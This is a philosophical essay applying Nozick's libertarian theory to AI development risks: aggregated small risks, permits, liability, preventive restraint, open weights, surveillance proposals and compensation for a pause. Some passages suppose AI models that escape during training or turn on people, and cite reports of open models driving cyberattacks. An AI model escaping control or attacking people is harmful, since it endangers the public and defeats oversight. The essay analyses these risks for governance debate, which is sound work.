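Nozick raises this problem on pages 73 and 74, where he imagines many people who each do something slightly risky. Together the acts frighten people, though no single one would. Nobody in particular is responsible for the fear, because people would probably be just as afraid if there were one act fewer. Nozick thinks there is a case for prohibiting the acts as a whole, but that forbidding every one would be too strict, since some could continue without causing trouble. He therefore needs to explain who has to stop.

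### The eleventh developer

Suppose people must tolerate a danger of less than 1% but may forbid a greater one. Eleven developers each plan a training run with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The risks are independent, so a disaster in one run makes a disaster in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one disaster from n runs is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For ten runs this is 0.996%, just under the limit. The eleventh run raises it to 1.095%. Real people might set the limit far below 1%, but the same problem would arise.

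Stopping the eleventh developer would reduce the total danger to 0.996%, but so would stopping any of the other ten. The eleventh developer's run adds 0.099 percentage points, slightly less than the first developer's run added. The eleventh differs from the others only in having started last, and even that difference disappears if all eleven start at the same time.

Some libertarians think that being the first to do something can earn a right to continue doing it. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard (1982) argued that an airport that makes noise over empty land acquires a right to keep making that much noise, so people who build houses there later can't complain. But he also held that a new airport is fully liable for the noise it sends over existing houses. AI developers are like the new airport, because most of the people they endanger were there before them. So under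 Rothbard's rule, the first ten developers have not earned a right to continue that the eleventh lacks.

Nozick can't let a government decide which developers may continue, as most people would, because he insists that a group has only the rights its members hold individually (p. 89). If one person has a right to do D and another has a right to do E, together they may do both, but they gain no new rights by joining forces. No individual has a right to decide that ten of eleven equally risky developers may continue and the other must stop, so a million individuals have no such right either, even if they all vote the same way.

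Nozick says that people could group together and prohibit the whole set of dangerous acts. A ban on all eleven runs would not single anyone out, but it would forbid ten runs that people would have to tolerate if there were no eleventh developer.

### Permits, holdouts and invisible hands

Nozick looks for other ways to limit the total risk. A central authority could tax each risky act or allow only the most valuable ones, but he points out on page 74 that nobody in a state of nature is entitled to do these things. The minimal state isn't entitled to do them either.

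The people who create the risk might instead agree among themselves to limit it. On page 89, Nozick suggests that they could draw lots for a fixed number of permits, which they might be allowed to sell. Eleven developers could draw for ten permits. If the loser expected to earn $500 million from its run and a winner expected only $200 million, the loser could buy the winner's permit for $300 million, and both would gain. The sale would leave the danger at 0.996%, and the permits would go to the developers that valued them most.

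Getting every developer to join is difficult. Suppose ten developers agree to the scheme and cautiously issue only nine permits, which reduces their combined danger to 0.896%. An eleventh developer that never joined can now go ahead without taking the total past 1%, and without entering the lottery that could have denied it a permit. Since every developer can foresee this, each would rather be the one that stays out. If the ten issue ten permits instead, the outsider's run does take the total past 1%, but they still have no reason to stop the outsider rather than one of themselves. The principle of fairness would let them make the outsider take part, but Nozick rejects that principle.

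The economist J. H. Dales proposed that governments sell transferable rights to pollute. In a footnote on page 81, Nozick calls the proposal elegant but regrets that a central authority must decide how much pollution to allow. A writer for Econlib objects less to tradable pollution rights, since libertarian principle offers no clean way to decide whose emissions are reasonable. That is a fair practical point, but Nozick would still have to ask how the seller acquired the right to sell permission to pollute.

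Nozick's last hope is an invisible-hand process, in which people pursuing their own interests produce a result that nobody planned. He explains the rise of the minimal state this way, but he admits that nobody has described a process that would keep small risks below a limit.

Rothbard's article on air pollution contains a possible answer. A single car emits too little smoke to be worth a lawsuit. But in Rothbard's ideal society, private companies own the roads, and neighbours can sue a road's owner for all the smoke that comes off it. To protect itself, the owner sets emission rules for every car. It may turn cars away because the road is its property, so nobody needs a right to choose which of other people's acts to forbid.

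A company that rents computers to AI developers could act like the road owner. If courts made it pay for disasters caused by models trained on its machines, it would have a reason to limit the total risk from its customers. This is more promising than the lottery, since a developer that refused the rules would have nowhere to train. But several companies own large data centres, and some of them also train frontier models. Each owner could keep its customers' total risk under 1% while the owners together exceeded it, which is the original problem with fewer participants. An owner could also lack the assets to pay for a disaster.

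### Nozick's note on pollution

Nozick's note on pollution, on pages 79 to 81, is his most practical treatment of small harms that add up. In his example, a factory does 20 cents' worth of damage to every American, for a total of about $68 million. If 500 factories do the same, each American loses $100 and still has no single factory worth suing. Nozick blames this on the cost of enforcing property rights, not on private property itself. He proposes group suits, in which law firms would earn their income from the winnings that nobody claimed.

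If every factory has to pay for the damage it does, those that can't pay will close, and nobody has to choose which ones may stay open. A similar charge might work for AI if developers had to pay for the risk they create. Each developer with a 0.1% chance of doing $1 trillion in harm would pay $1 billion, and those whose training runs were worth less than that would drop out.

But such a charge wouldn't keep the total risk under any particular limit. If all eleven runs were worth more than $1 billion, they would all go ahead and the total risk would be 1.095%. People might accept this if the disaster would destroy only property, but a payment doesn't compensate them for a risk to their lives that they would have refused.

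Group suits also fit badly with the rest of Nozick's theory, because the law firm acts for people who never hired it. Rothbard thought a lawsuit should bind only those who had joined it, and called anything else "the height of presumption". According to the blog Natural Rights Libertarian, Nozick's position on pollution can be reconciled with his general view of rights, but he does not try to do so in his note.

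### Libertarians on smoke and carbon

Air pollution and climate change pose the same problem with millions or billions of contributors. Rothbard took a severe position in 1982, arguing that polluters who act separately are each liable only for their own part of the damage, and that the victim must prove beyond a reasonable doubt which polluter caused which part. He acknowledged that most victims of air pollution would get very little under this rule. His position is consistent, but it means that enough polluters acting separately can ruin someone's lungs without any of them owing compensation.

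The philosopher Matt Zwolinski thinks libertarians go wrong in two opposite ways. In his essay *Libertarianism and Pollution*, he points out that an absolute ban on aggression would forbid even shining a flashlight at someone, since the light enters their eyes without permission, but that judging each act by its own results misses the most serious pollution, because no one person's contribution does much harm. In a longer article with the same title, Zwolinski (2014) examined the solutions of Nozick, Rothbard and Mack. He found none entirely successful, but thought all three were aiming at a rule of "live and let live".

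That phrase comes from Baron Bramwell, a judge in an 1862 English case about a man who burned bricks near his neighbour's house (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2014). Bramwell thought neighbours must put up with one another's ordinary activities, such as burning weeds, because everyone does such things and gains from being free to do them. Making bricks was not an ordinary use of land, so the neighbour could complain. A frontier training run is much more like burning bricks than burning weeds.

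Shahar, in *Justice and Climate Change* (2009), distinguished greenhouse gas emissions from other small influences on the weather. Flying a kite might, through a long chain of causes, produce a tornado, but it might just as easily prevent one, so it doesn't make anyone less safe overall. Emitting greenhouse gases does make people less safe, because it increases the total damage the climate is likely to cause. Shahar suggested that a right not to be put at greater risk could explain the difference. He didn't claim to have shown that people have this right, and he left open how to divide responsibility among billions of contributors.

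In *Libertarianism, Climate Change, and Individual Responsibility*, Torpman (2021) tried to avoid adding contributions together. He argued that each person's emissions cross other people's boundaries because the gas physically reaches those people, even if it does them no harm. In his view, people who emit only what they need to live implicitly accept the same from others, but they haven't accepted anyone's luxury emissions. Each person is therefore responsible for their own luxury emissions, and nobody has to find a limit for the total.

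Torpman's argument is harder to use against AI developers, because a training run that goes well puts nothing into anyone's lungs. It crosses a boundary only if imposing a risk counts as crossing one, and Torpman deliberately left risk out of his article.

He also discussed people who offset their emissions, for example by paying for new forests. A developer could say it offsets its risk by sharing its safety research with rivals. In the example of the eleven developers, the eleventh developer's research would have to cut the risk of each of the other ten runs from 0.1% to 0.09% just to return the total risk to about what it was before that developer arrived. As Torpman says of carbon, an offset counts only if the reduction wouldn't have happened anyway.

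### Parfit's harmless torturers

The British philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether a harm can be too small to matter. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that gives every victim an electric shock too weak to notice on its own. They all press at once, and every victim spends eight hours in agony. Each torturer can truthfully say that his own button press made no noticeable difference to any victim. Parfit thought each of them acted just as wrongly as someone who tortured one victim on his own.

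Philosophers have found this conclusion easier to accept than to explain. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that people shouldn't ignore tiny effects on large numbers of people, but thought Parfit's main arguments for it were highly questionable. Parfit had suggested that it might be better to look at what the torturers do together, but he changed his mind in an unfinished paper, *What We Together Do* (1988), deciding that nobody ever needs to appeal to the effects of a whole group's acts.

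McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, offered an explanation that an individualist could use. He supposed that each shock was just strong enough to notice, and compared Parfit's torturers with a thousand people who each give a weak shock to a separate thousand victims. Each person causes as much pain as one of Parfit's torturers, but a million people are slightly annoyed and nobody is in agony, which McMahan thought was much less wrong. In his view, Parfit's torturers act so badly because each knowingly adds to the terrible suffering of particular people. They don't have to be working together, since a man who added his shock to the pain of 999 insect bites would be acting just as wrongly.

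A follower of Nozick might object to adding these risks together, because Nozick refuses to add up losses that fall on different people. But if eleven developers each expose a woman to a 0.1% risk, she bears the whole combined risk of 1.095% herself, so adding the risks doesn't ignore the separateness of persons.

McMahan's explanation still doesn't single out the eleventh developer. It implies that all thousand torturers act equally wrongly, so presumably it implies that either all eleven developers act wrongly or none do. This is easy to accept about torturers, because nothing of value is lost if they all stop, but harder to accept about developers, because some of their models might cure diseases.

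The political theorist Elizabeth Kahn argues that people whose acts combine to cause serious harm have a duty to help create institutions that can prevent it, and sometimes to hold back in the meantime. It seems reasonable to ask this of AI companies. Nozick could agree that they have this duty, but he argues (pp. 90–93) that a person's duty does not always give others the right to enforce it.

### When the risks depend on one another

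The eleven developers' risks were independent, but real AI risks probably aren't. Developers use similar methods, hire one another's staff and watch one another's progress. The table shows how much this could matter.

| How the risks are related | Danger from ten developers | Danger from eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.1% each | 0.996% | 1.095% |
| A single shared flaw, 0.1% likely, would make every run fail | 0.1% | 0.1% |
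| Independent, but the eleventh developer's arrival makes everyone hurry, raising each run's risk to 0.15% | 0.996% | 1.638% |

If all the models share one possible flaw, the eleventh run adds nothing to the chance of disaster. But stopping ten of the eleven developers wouldn't reduce that chance either, because the remaining model would have the same flaw. Every developer could correctly argue that stopping it alone would be pointless. The sensible response is to find out whether the flaw exists before anyone goes ahead, which the duty to investigate already requires of each developer.

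If competition makes every developer careless, the eleventh developer's arrival raises the total risk by 0.64 percentage points instead of 0.1. Most of that increase comes from the other ten, who chose to spend less time on safety, so it is a weaker reason to stop the eleventh than it first appears. Similarly, a shopkeeper who stops checking his gas heater because a rival has opened across the road can't blame the rival if the heater explodes.

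### The unilateralist's curse

Developers may also disagree about whether a model is safe. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they called the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can do something that affects everyone, it will happen if only the most optimistic member thinks it is a good idea. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody has made a serious mistake.

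Suppose a type of model is too dangerous to build, and each developer has a 90% chance of recognizing this. A single developer has a 10% chance of going ahead by mistake. If there are eleven developers and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 69%

If the developers all followed the majority's opinion, the chance of a mistake would be only about 0.03%. Nozick wouldn't let the majority impose its opinion on a developer that disagreed, but his epistemic principle gives that developer a reason to listen. If a developer knows that ten competent rivals have examined the same project and rejected it as too dangerous, it isn't in the best feasible position to judge the project until it has found out why they rejected it.

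This is a better reason to stop one developer than the order in which the developers started, and it doesn't require any group right. But it applies only when the others held back because of the danger. If they simply lacked the money, their inaction isn't evidence about safety.

### "If we don't build it, a rival will"

A developer may also defend a dangerous run by saying that a rival would do it anyway. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) explained why such defences trouble consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. If one person's act makes no difference, consequentialists seem unable to condemn it, even when many such acts together are disastrous.

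Full compensation has a similar problem, because it depends on how the victims would have fared without the act. If a rival would have caused the same disaster a month later, the developer might owe the victims only for the lost month. The rival could say the same about the developer, and the victims would get almost nothing from either.

Side constraints give Nozick a firmer answer about whether the act is permissible. They restrict what a person does to others, whatever would have happened without him, so a hired killer still acts wrongly even if his client had a second killer ready.

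In the more persuasive version of the defence, the developer claims to be safer than its rival. If a careful company with a 0.1% risk took the place of a careless one with a 0.2% risk, everyone would be better off. But this depends on the careless company stopping. If both go ahead, the careful company has added to the danger.

A follower of Nozick should hesitate even when the careless company would stop. In Nozick's example, an official may not punish an innocent man to calm a mob. Likewise, if the careful company's run would violate people's rights, the company can't justify it as a way of preventing a worse violation by someone else. The company doesn't need that justification if its risk is low enough to violate nobody's rights.

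### Compute thresholds

Governments have begun to separate large contributors from small ones by the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer may present evidence that it doesn't. A California law signed in September 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

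Size can be a fairer basis than order of arrival for choosing which run to stop. Suppose one large run has a 0.6% risk and ten small runs have a 0.05% risk each, for a total of about 1.1%. Stopping the large run would reduce the total to 0.5%, while stopping any one small run would leave it above 1%. People who want to reduce the danger and interfere with as few developers as possible should start with the large run. But that run's own risk is below 1%, so Nozick would ask what right they have to stop it while letting the small ones continue.

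The European and Californian rules mostly avoid this objection because they don't limit how many developers may continue. They require every developer above the threshold to assess its risks and disclose information, and a follower of Nozick who thinks people may demand evidence of safety could accept much of that. The thresholds would be harder to defend if they were used to limit the number of developers.

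Compute thresholds are also only a rough guide to danger. Better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a training run just below the threshold may eventually be more dangerous than an older one above it. And if a rule ignored everything below the threshold, many developers could train models just under it, and their risks would add up in the same way.

### Equal shares of the risk

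The best individualist solution gives every developer the same limit. Each person could have a right that each developer keep its risk low enough for the total to stay within 1% if every similar developer did the same. For eleven developers, the limit would be

1 − 0.99^(1/11) ≈ 0.091%

All eleven developers would have to make their runs about 9% safer. Anyone could object to a developer that refused, and would be defending only his own rights. This would not require a lottery, a vote or a right that belongs only to groups.

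This solution makes people's rights depend on how many others are doing the same thing. If the number of developers rose to 100, the limit would fall to 0.01%, and a company that had changed nothing would begin to violate people's rights. That sounds odd, but Nozick accepts something similar about property. On page 180, he says the owner of a water hole may not charge whatever he likes if all the other water holes in the desert dry up, even though he did not cause the drought.

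The more serious problem is that somebody has to choose the 1% and count the developers. One person might count eleven companies and allow each a 0.091% risk, while another includes every startup that might join them and allows each 0.01%. The second would then be entitled, by their own count, to stop developers whom the first would permit. They need a single public rule, which is what Rabinowitz wanted officials to provide. Nozick can't easily accept that, because the officials would be deciding where people's rights end, not just enforcing rights people already had.

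An individualist could reject this consequence and insist that each run is permissible as long as its own risk is below 1%. But a hundred developers, each with an independent risk of 0.1%, would together create a 9.5% chance of disaster, and a thousand would create a 63% chance. The people in danger would have no right to stop any of them.

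## May developers be restrained before they do anything wrong?

People who are permitted to stop a dangerous training run still have to decide how early to step in. They could wait until the run starts or stop the developer a year earlier, when it orders the chips. Nozick discusses when restraint may begin in his sixth chapter because his theory of risk seemed to permit too much. If self-defence allows a protective agency to forbid unreliable punishment, the agency might claim that self-defence also allows it to stop people from joining a rival, since the rival could grow strong enough to threaten the first agency's clients.

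### The device and the arms build-up

On page 126, Nozick compares two dangers that one country might pose to another. Suppose country Y is buying weapons, and neutral experts think there is a 5% chance it will attack country X within ten years. X is not allowed to start a war over this. Suppose instead that Y's scientists have built a device with a 5% chance of conquering X and a 95% chance of doing nothing. Y has committed itself to using the device within a week, and the countdown has begun. Nozick thinks X may attack, or threaten to attack unless Y dismantles the device within two days.

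The chance is 5% either way, so probability can't explain the difference. Nozick's explanation is that Y has nothing left to decide once the countdown begins, so if the device works, Y has already done what conquers X. By contrast, Y's weapons will hurt nobody unless its leaders later choose to attack. But not every later act counts as a new choice. A general who orders an attack can't say that the harm depends on whether his soldiers obey.

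On page 127, Nozick tentatively proposes a further-decision principle, under which nobody may forbid an act that would be harmless without a later, major decision to do wrong. The test is whether the act would still be dangerous if the person could never make that later decision. The principle doesn't protect a planned step towards wrongdoing. If Y announces that it will attack as soon as it has enough weapons, X needn't wait, because Y has already decided to do wrong.

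One objection is that X may be too weak to defend itself by the time Y decides to attack. Nozick answers that it is "not absurd" to make X wait, as long as Y has good reasons for the early steps and they don't commit Y to any later wrong (pp. 128–129). This is a cautious reply, and he admits he hasn't supplied the theory that would explain why the distinction matters.

### Three versions of the principle

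Nozick gives three versions on page 128. They run here from the strictest, which leaves people the least room to forbid things, to the most lenient:

1. People may forbid only the passing of the last clear point at which someone could reverse the last wrong decision needed for the harm.
2. People may forbid only the last wrong decision needed for the harm.
3. People may forbid any wrong decision and any act based on it, as well as dangerous acts that need no further wrong decision.

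Suppose a man decides to poison his neighbour's well, buys the poison, and then, standing over the well, decides to pour it in. The most lenient version lets others stop him when he buys the poison, because he is already acting on a wrong decision. The middle version makes them wait until he decides at the well to pour it in, and the strictest makes them wait until he is about to tip the bottle past the point of no return. No version lets them stop a farmer who buys the same poison for rats, even if having it makes him slightly more likely to poison a neighbour one day.

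Nozick doesn't choose between the versions, since all three protect people who join a rival agency. The choice matters more for AI. If a company has decided to train a model it knows is far too dangerous, only the most lenient version clearly lets others stop it from buying the chips. That version is also the most plausible, because it is hard to see why the neighbour should have to let a known poisoner reach the well.

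### Preventive restraint and the resort

Nozick uses "preventive restraint" for any restriction on people meant to lower the risk that they will violate others' rights (p. 142). He includes gun control, orders to report to an official once a week, and rules that keep some people out of certain places at certain hours. The most severe kind is preventive detention, which means locking someone up because he seems much more likely than others to commit a crime.

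Many people would call preventive restraint unjust because the person restrained might never hurt anyone. Nozick points out that the same complaint applies to the ban on private punishment, which every legal system includes. A man who judges guilt by reading tea leaves might punish only guilty people, but the dominant agency stops him anyway. Nozick says he doesn't know whether preventive restraint differs in justice from such bans. He thinks the further-decision principle may help. It rules out restraining someone if the feared harm depends on a wrong decision he hasn't yet made.

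Even where restraint is permissible, the people who impose it must compensate those they restrain for the disadvantage. For detention, Nozick thinks this might require a fenced and guarded area with resort hotels and recreational facilities. The public could charge detainees for rent and food only if they could still earn about as much as before, and then no more than they normally paid. If outsiders tried to get themselves sent there, that would show the place was more than good enough. Nozick describes such resorts to show supporters of detention what they would have to pay for, not to propose building them, and he asks whether any amount of luxury could make up for living among so many dangerous people. He concludes on page 144 that the further-decision principle and the cost of compensation leave "little, if any, scope" for legitimate preventive restraint.

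### Training, releasing, publishing and buying chips

Under the further-decision principle, whether AI developers may be restrained in advance depends on what they are doing. The weights in the table are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and change the model.

| Act | What must still happen before anyone is harmed | Nozick's closest example | May others forbid it? |
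|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model that might act harmfully on its own | Nothing, if the model could escape during training | The device | Yes, if the chance is high enough |
| Releasing a model to users | Nothing, if the model itself might attack people; otherwise a user must misuse it | The device or the bank-alarm plans | Yes for the model's own attacks; unclear for misuse |
| Publishing a model's weights | Usually, someone must download the model and misuse it | The bank-alarm plans | Nozick leaves this open |
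| Buying chips | The developer must decide to do something dangerous with them | The arms build-up | No, unless the purchase is part of a plan to do wrong |

A limit on how many chips a company may own is the easiest case. It resembles gun control, which Nozick counts as preventive restraint, because the company can use the chips to forecast the weather or train a harmless model. But if a company has announced a training run so dangerous that others may forbid it, buying chips for that run is a planned step towards a wrong, like a country arming for an attack it has announced.

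Nozick's principle is harder to apply to training. It protects early steps only when the harm depends on a later wrong decision. Buying weapons qualifies because a country's weapons do harm only if its leaders make a plainly wrong decision. A developer that intends to release its model can't fully rely on the principle, even if the model can't hurt anyone before then. Its tests might miss a problem, and it could release a dangerous model in good faith, causing a disaster without anyone choosing to do wrong. Unless the model might escape during training, people worried about the release could still wait and forbid only that, which would restrict the developer less than a ban on training.

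A developer also cannot protect a dangerous run from restraint by dividing it into stages. Suppose its managers vote every Friday to continue. In a footnote on page 127, Nozick says that a process can be dangerous in the relevant way even if someone has to reaffirm an earlier decision while it is under way. The Friday votes only reaffirm the decision to start, unless the managers have learned something that makes continuing a new choice.

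### Is an AI model's choice a further decision?

If a model turns on people, it may do so after comparing several plans and picking one. The developer could argue that this was a further decision made by the model.

This defence doesn't fit the main part of Nozick's principle, which concerns later decisions by the same person. He asks whether the "thrust toward wrong" is already beyond that person's control (p. 129). A developer that starts a model it can't stop has nothing left to decide, whatever happens inside the model. Nozick says the device in his example might be probabilistic, and nobody would think better of Y if the device chose its outcome by a complicated calculation instead of by spinning a wheel.

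The developer might then compare the model to a bank robber, whose choice to rob is his alone, not that of whoever published the alarm plans. But we treat a robber's choice as his own partly because he can be held responsible for it. A court can punish him, his victims can sue him, and the prospect of prison may deter him. Until people can hold models responsible in the same way, a model is more like a vicious dog. A man who lets such a dog loose in a park is to blame if it bites someone, even if the dog chose to bite.

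Nozick says on page 143 that preventive restraint might seem legitimate for people whom others view as mechanisms already set in motion, unable to decide against doing wrong. It is fairly natural to view a machine this way, though disturbing to view a human being so.

Some future AI systems might be persons with rights of their own. Locking one up because of what it might decide would then raise the same objection as locking up a human for that reason. Forbidding a company to create it would not raise that objection, because the ban would restrain only the company. The company might reply that parents may have children even though a few children grow up to be murderers. The comparison is partly fair, but any particular child is very unlikely to become a murderer, and the police can deal with one murderer. Few people would want to forbid a model that was as unlikely to kill and as easy to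 stop.

### Open weights and the bank-alarm plans

Nozick's example of publishing plans of bank alarm systems closely resembles releasing a model's weights. The publisher steals nothing, and the plans would be harmless if nobody decided to rob a bank. On page 127, Nozick notes that his first statement of the principle would protect the publisher. He thinks the best candidates for a ban are acts that people could do only to help wrongdoers, but he doubts there are many, since one can always imagine an eccentric with an odd but innocent reason. He then sets the question aside. On page 142, he adds that a law against publishing the plans wouldn't be preventive restraint, presumably because the publisher isn't the person who might commit the robbery.

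Open weights are a poor candidate for a ban by this test. Students, hospitals and small companies can use an open model for ordinary work, whereas few people need to know how to disable a bank's alarm.

But criminals use open models too. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* about attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents to break into computers. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It attributed the attackers' low costs largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorized access to models that companies keep on their own computers.

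The warning supports part of the case against open weights. Martin reports that the frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run on a large scale. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can cut off a customer who turns out to be a criminal, which the publisher of an open model can't do. But the NCSC didn't say how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access, so a ban on publishing weights might just send attackers to the resellers. Even the attack software has an innocent use, since security teams originally used the frameworks to test their own defences. The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

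A bank that learns of the leak can change its alarm, and a company can repair its computers. This is a reasonable answer to the company, but a less reasonable one to a patient whose records a hacker steals from a careless hospital, because the patient can't repair the hospital's computers.

The publisher may also share the blame for an attack, even if the robber is fully responsible. Nozick says on page 130 that responsibility "is not a bucket" that empties as people share it out. If two men commit a murder together, each may receive the full sentence. But his examples are people who join in a crime or persuade others to commit one, and a developer that publishes a model for students and programmers has done neither. It would be much more open to blame if it advertised the model to burglars.

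The discussion so far concerns misuse. If the model might attack people by itself, publishing it is like handing out copies of the device, because the model could cause harm without a criminal using it.

### Huemer's case for an intrusive state

Nozick's principle assumes that people can usually wait for a wrong decision and still stop the harm. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), argues that technology may take this chance away. Huemer, who is sympathetic to libertarianism, calls the argument one of the few against it that is hard to answer. Despite the title, he is defending a very intrusive state and not concentration camps or censorship:

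1. As technology advances, people can produce larger effects with less money, time and skill.
2. Almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. A machine that designs medicines could design a virus.
3. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply.
4. Among eight billion people, at least one will want to.
5. Humanity will therefore die out soon after that point unless somebody can stop every such person.

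The argument for restraining developers in advance requires only a tiny number of people to be dangerous. If one person in a billion wanted to destroy the world, there would be about eight such people.

Huemer considers three remedies. Governments could control only the most dangerous technologies, as they do with nuclear weapons, but they may not recognize every danger in advance. People could build defences, but destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. During the Cold War, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviet Union that if it built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles, and the Soviets gave up the idea. The third remedy is to watch everyone all the time, including officials, though Huemer asks his readers to suggest something better.

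He also multiplies small risks by the 100 trillion people who might live over the next million years. A follower of Nozick can ignore that step, since people who never exist have no rights, and still find the argument troubling because of the risk to the eight billion people alive today.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) develops a similar idea in more detail. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and it cannot be un-invented. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known beforehand that nuclear bombs would be much harder to make than that.

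The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in the world's output that lasts over ten years. At present, governments can't reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, and countries can't reliably solve the worst problems they share. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

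If a black ball let anyone cause mass destruction, Bostrom thinks governments would need to catch people while they were still preparing an attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs examine the recordings and pass anything suspicious to officers, who can send a drone or the police. Monitoring everyone in the world would cost $140 a person each year, which is less than 1% of world output.

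The further-decision principle seems to forbid making everyone wear a camera all day. Nozick counts a weekly visit to an official as preventive restraint, and the camera is far more intrusive. Yet waiting for the last wrong decision would be disastrous if that decision came minutes before a city exploded. Nozick could require X to wait because X, though weaker later, might still be able to fight, but the people of a destroyed city couldn't defend themselves. His unsettled exception for a "catastrophic moral horror" might then apply, but only if the black ball exists. Suspecting that somebody will one day invent one doesn't justify putting cameras on eight billion people.

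### Replies about surveillance and abuse

Several critics doubt that the danger is as great as Huemer and Bostrom fear. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that technological development need not continue. The rarity of such people helps only a little, because with some technologies one person could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Stopping technological development would require a great deal of restraint. Replying in 2018 to an early version of the hypothesis, the economist Robin Hanson also doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too heavily on stronger government.

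A more serious reply is that the watchers may be worse than the people they watch. One reader of *The Case for Tyranny* pointed out that states have been the most effective means yet of destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed that governments create such risks, but thought that individuals would create far more if each could destroy the world. He reasoned that almost any large group would decide against destroying it, but that at least one of eight billion people acting separately would choose to do so.

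This works for the decision to destroy humanity, which hardly any government would want to make. It works much less well for oppression, since many governments have wanted to oppress people and some have had wide support. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a surveillance state would probably do more harm than good even if a black ball were coming, and certainly would unless people found new ways to constrain the state. A commenter defended Bostrom, saying he calls for mass surveillance only under very specific assumptions, such as a technology that lets one person start a pandemic that kills billions.

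Bostrom acknowledges that even an unused surveillance system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for a later government to switch on. He suggests requiring several independent groups to approve each use, but leaves open whether this would work. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is very reluctant to accept such a system and suspects there are other solutions. But he notes that Apple knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about the average citizen, and seems to have done people relatively little harm. This comparison is only mildly reassuring, because Apple has no power to arrest people. Nielsen also wonders whether careful design could produce surveillance that protects liberty, since most existing systems have had little outside oversight or competition.

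A better answer for a libertarian is to restrain as few people as possible. If an AI model would let anyone make a plague, governments could stop a handful of developers from publishing it, or they could watch everybody who might download it. Stopping the developers conflicts with Nozick's first statement of the further-decision principle, because the danger depends on other people's choices, but it interferes with far fewer people, and far less deeply, than watching everybody would. Bostrom similarly suggests starting with narrow measures in biology, such as background checks for some laboratory workers and better tracking of dangerous materials.

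The blog post *AI doomers will doom us* replies that narrow measures wouldn't stay narrow. To enforce a limit on AI chips, officials would have to watch every chip factory and check for unusual electricity use in case somebody had built a secret one. This argument seems exaggerated for the largest training runs, which need huge data centres that are hard to hide. It will be more persuasive if developers learn to train dangerous models with much less computing power, because officials would then have to inspect ordinary offices and eventually homes.

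### Dangerous acts and dangerous people

Bostrom suggests that frightened governments might also jail anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Nozick's theory treats restraining people before they do wrong very differently from stopping a dangerous machine. He would let a country act against a spinning roulette wheel that had a 2.5% chance of inflicting a war on it, but he would not jail a man because a profile gave him a 2.5% chance of becoming a terrorist. The cases differ because the man may never decide to hurt anyone, whereas the wheel is already spinning.

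The same distinction applies to AI companies. Suppose a developer has concealed two serious accidents. This is evidence that its next training run may be unsafe, so people can reasonably demand more proof of safety before it goes ahead. They are restricting an act, and the developer can end the restriction by making the run safer. It would be different to ban the company's founder from working on AI for life because a psychologist predicted that he would be reckless. A court might impose such a ban as punishment if hiding the accidents had wronged someone, but being predicted to be reckless isn't a crime, and he could do little to disprove the prediction.

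Governments can word a rule as a restriction on an act when it really targets particular people. A law that stopped everyone from starting a particular kind of dangerous run would restrict an act, but a law that stopped one country's companies from buying chips, whatever their plans for them, would rest on a prediction about what those companies might later decide. Under the further-decision principle, the government would need evidence that a particular company had already decided to do something wrong.

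## If AI development is paused, who is owed compensation?

Nozick's principle of compensation may require a government to pay the people disadvantaged when it stops a company from training a dangerous model, even if the ban is permissible. An AI pause, meaning a halt to training or releasing models above some level of capability, would cost many people money, but the principle would entitle few of them to compensation.

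### The driver, the roulette player and the factory

On pages 78 and 79, Nozick discusses a man with epilepsy who wants to drive. He may have a seizure at the wheel and kill someone, so other people have a reason to stop him. But he might also never hurt anybody, and nobody can tell in advance which epileptic drivers will be harmless. Nozick asks why such a man should "bear the full burden of our inability". Life without a car is hard in a country built around cars, and taxis cost money. Nozick thinks the people who gain safety from the ban should compensate him.

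Other people whose dangerous acts are stopped have no such claim. If you stop a man from playing Russian roulette on you, you owe him nothing. If a manufacturer wants to use an efficient process that could go badly wrong, his neighbours may stop him without paying for his lost profits.

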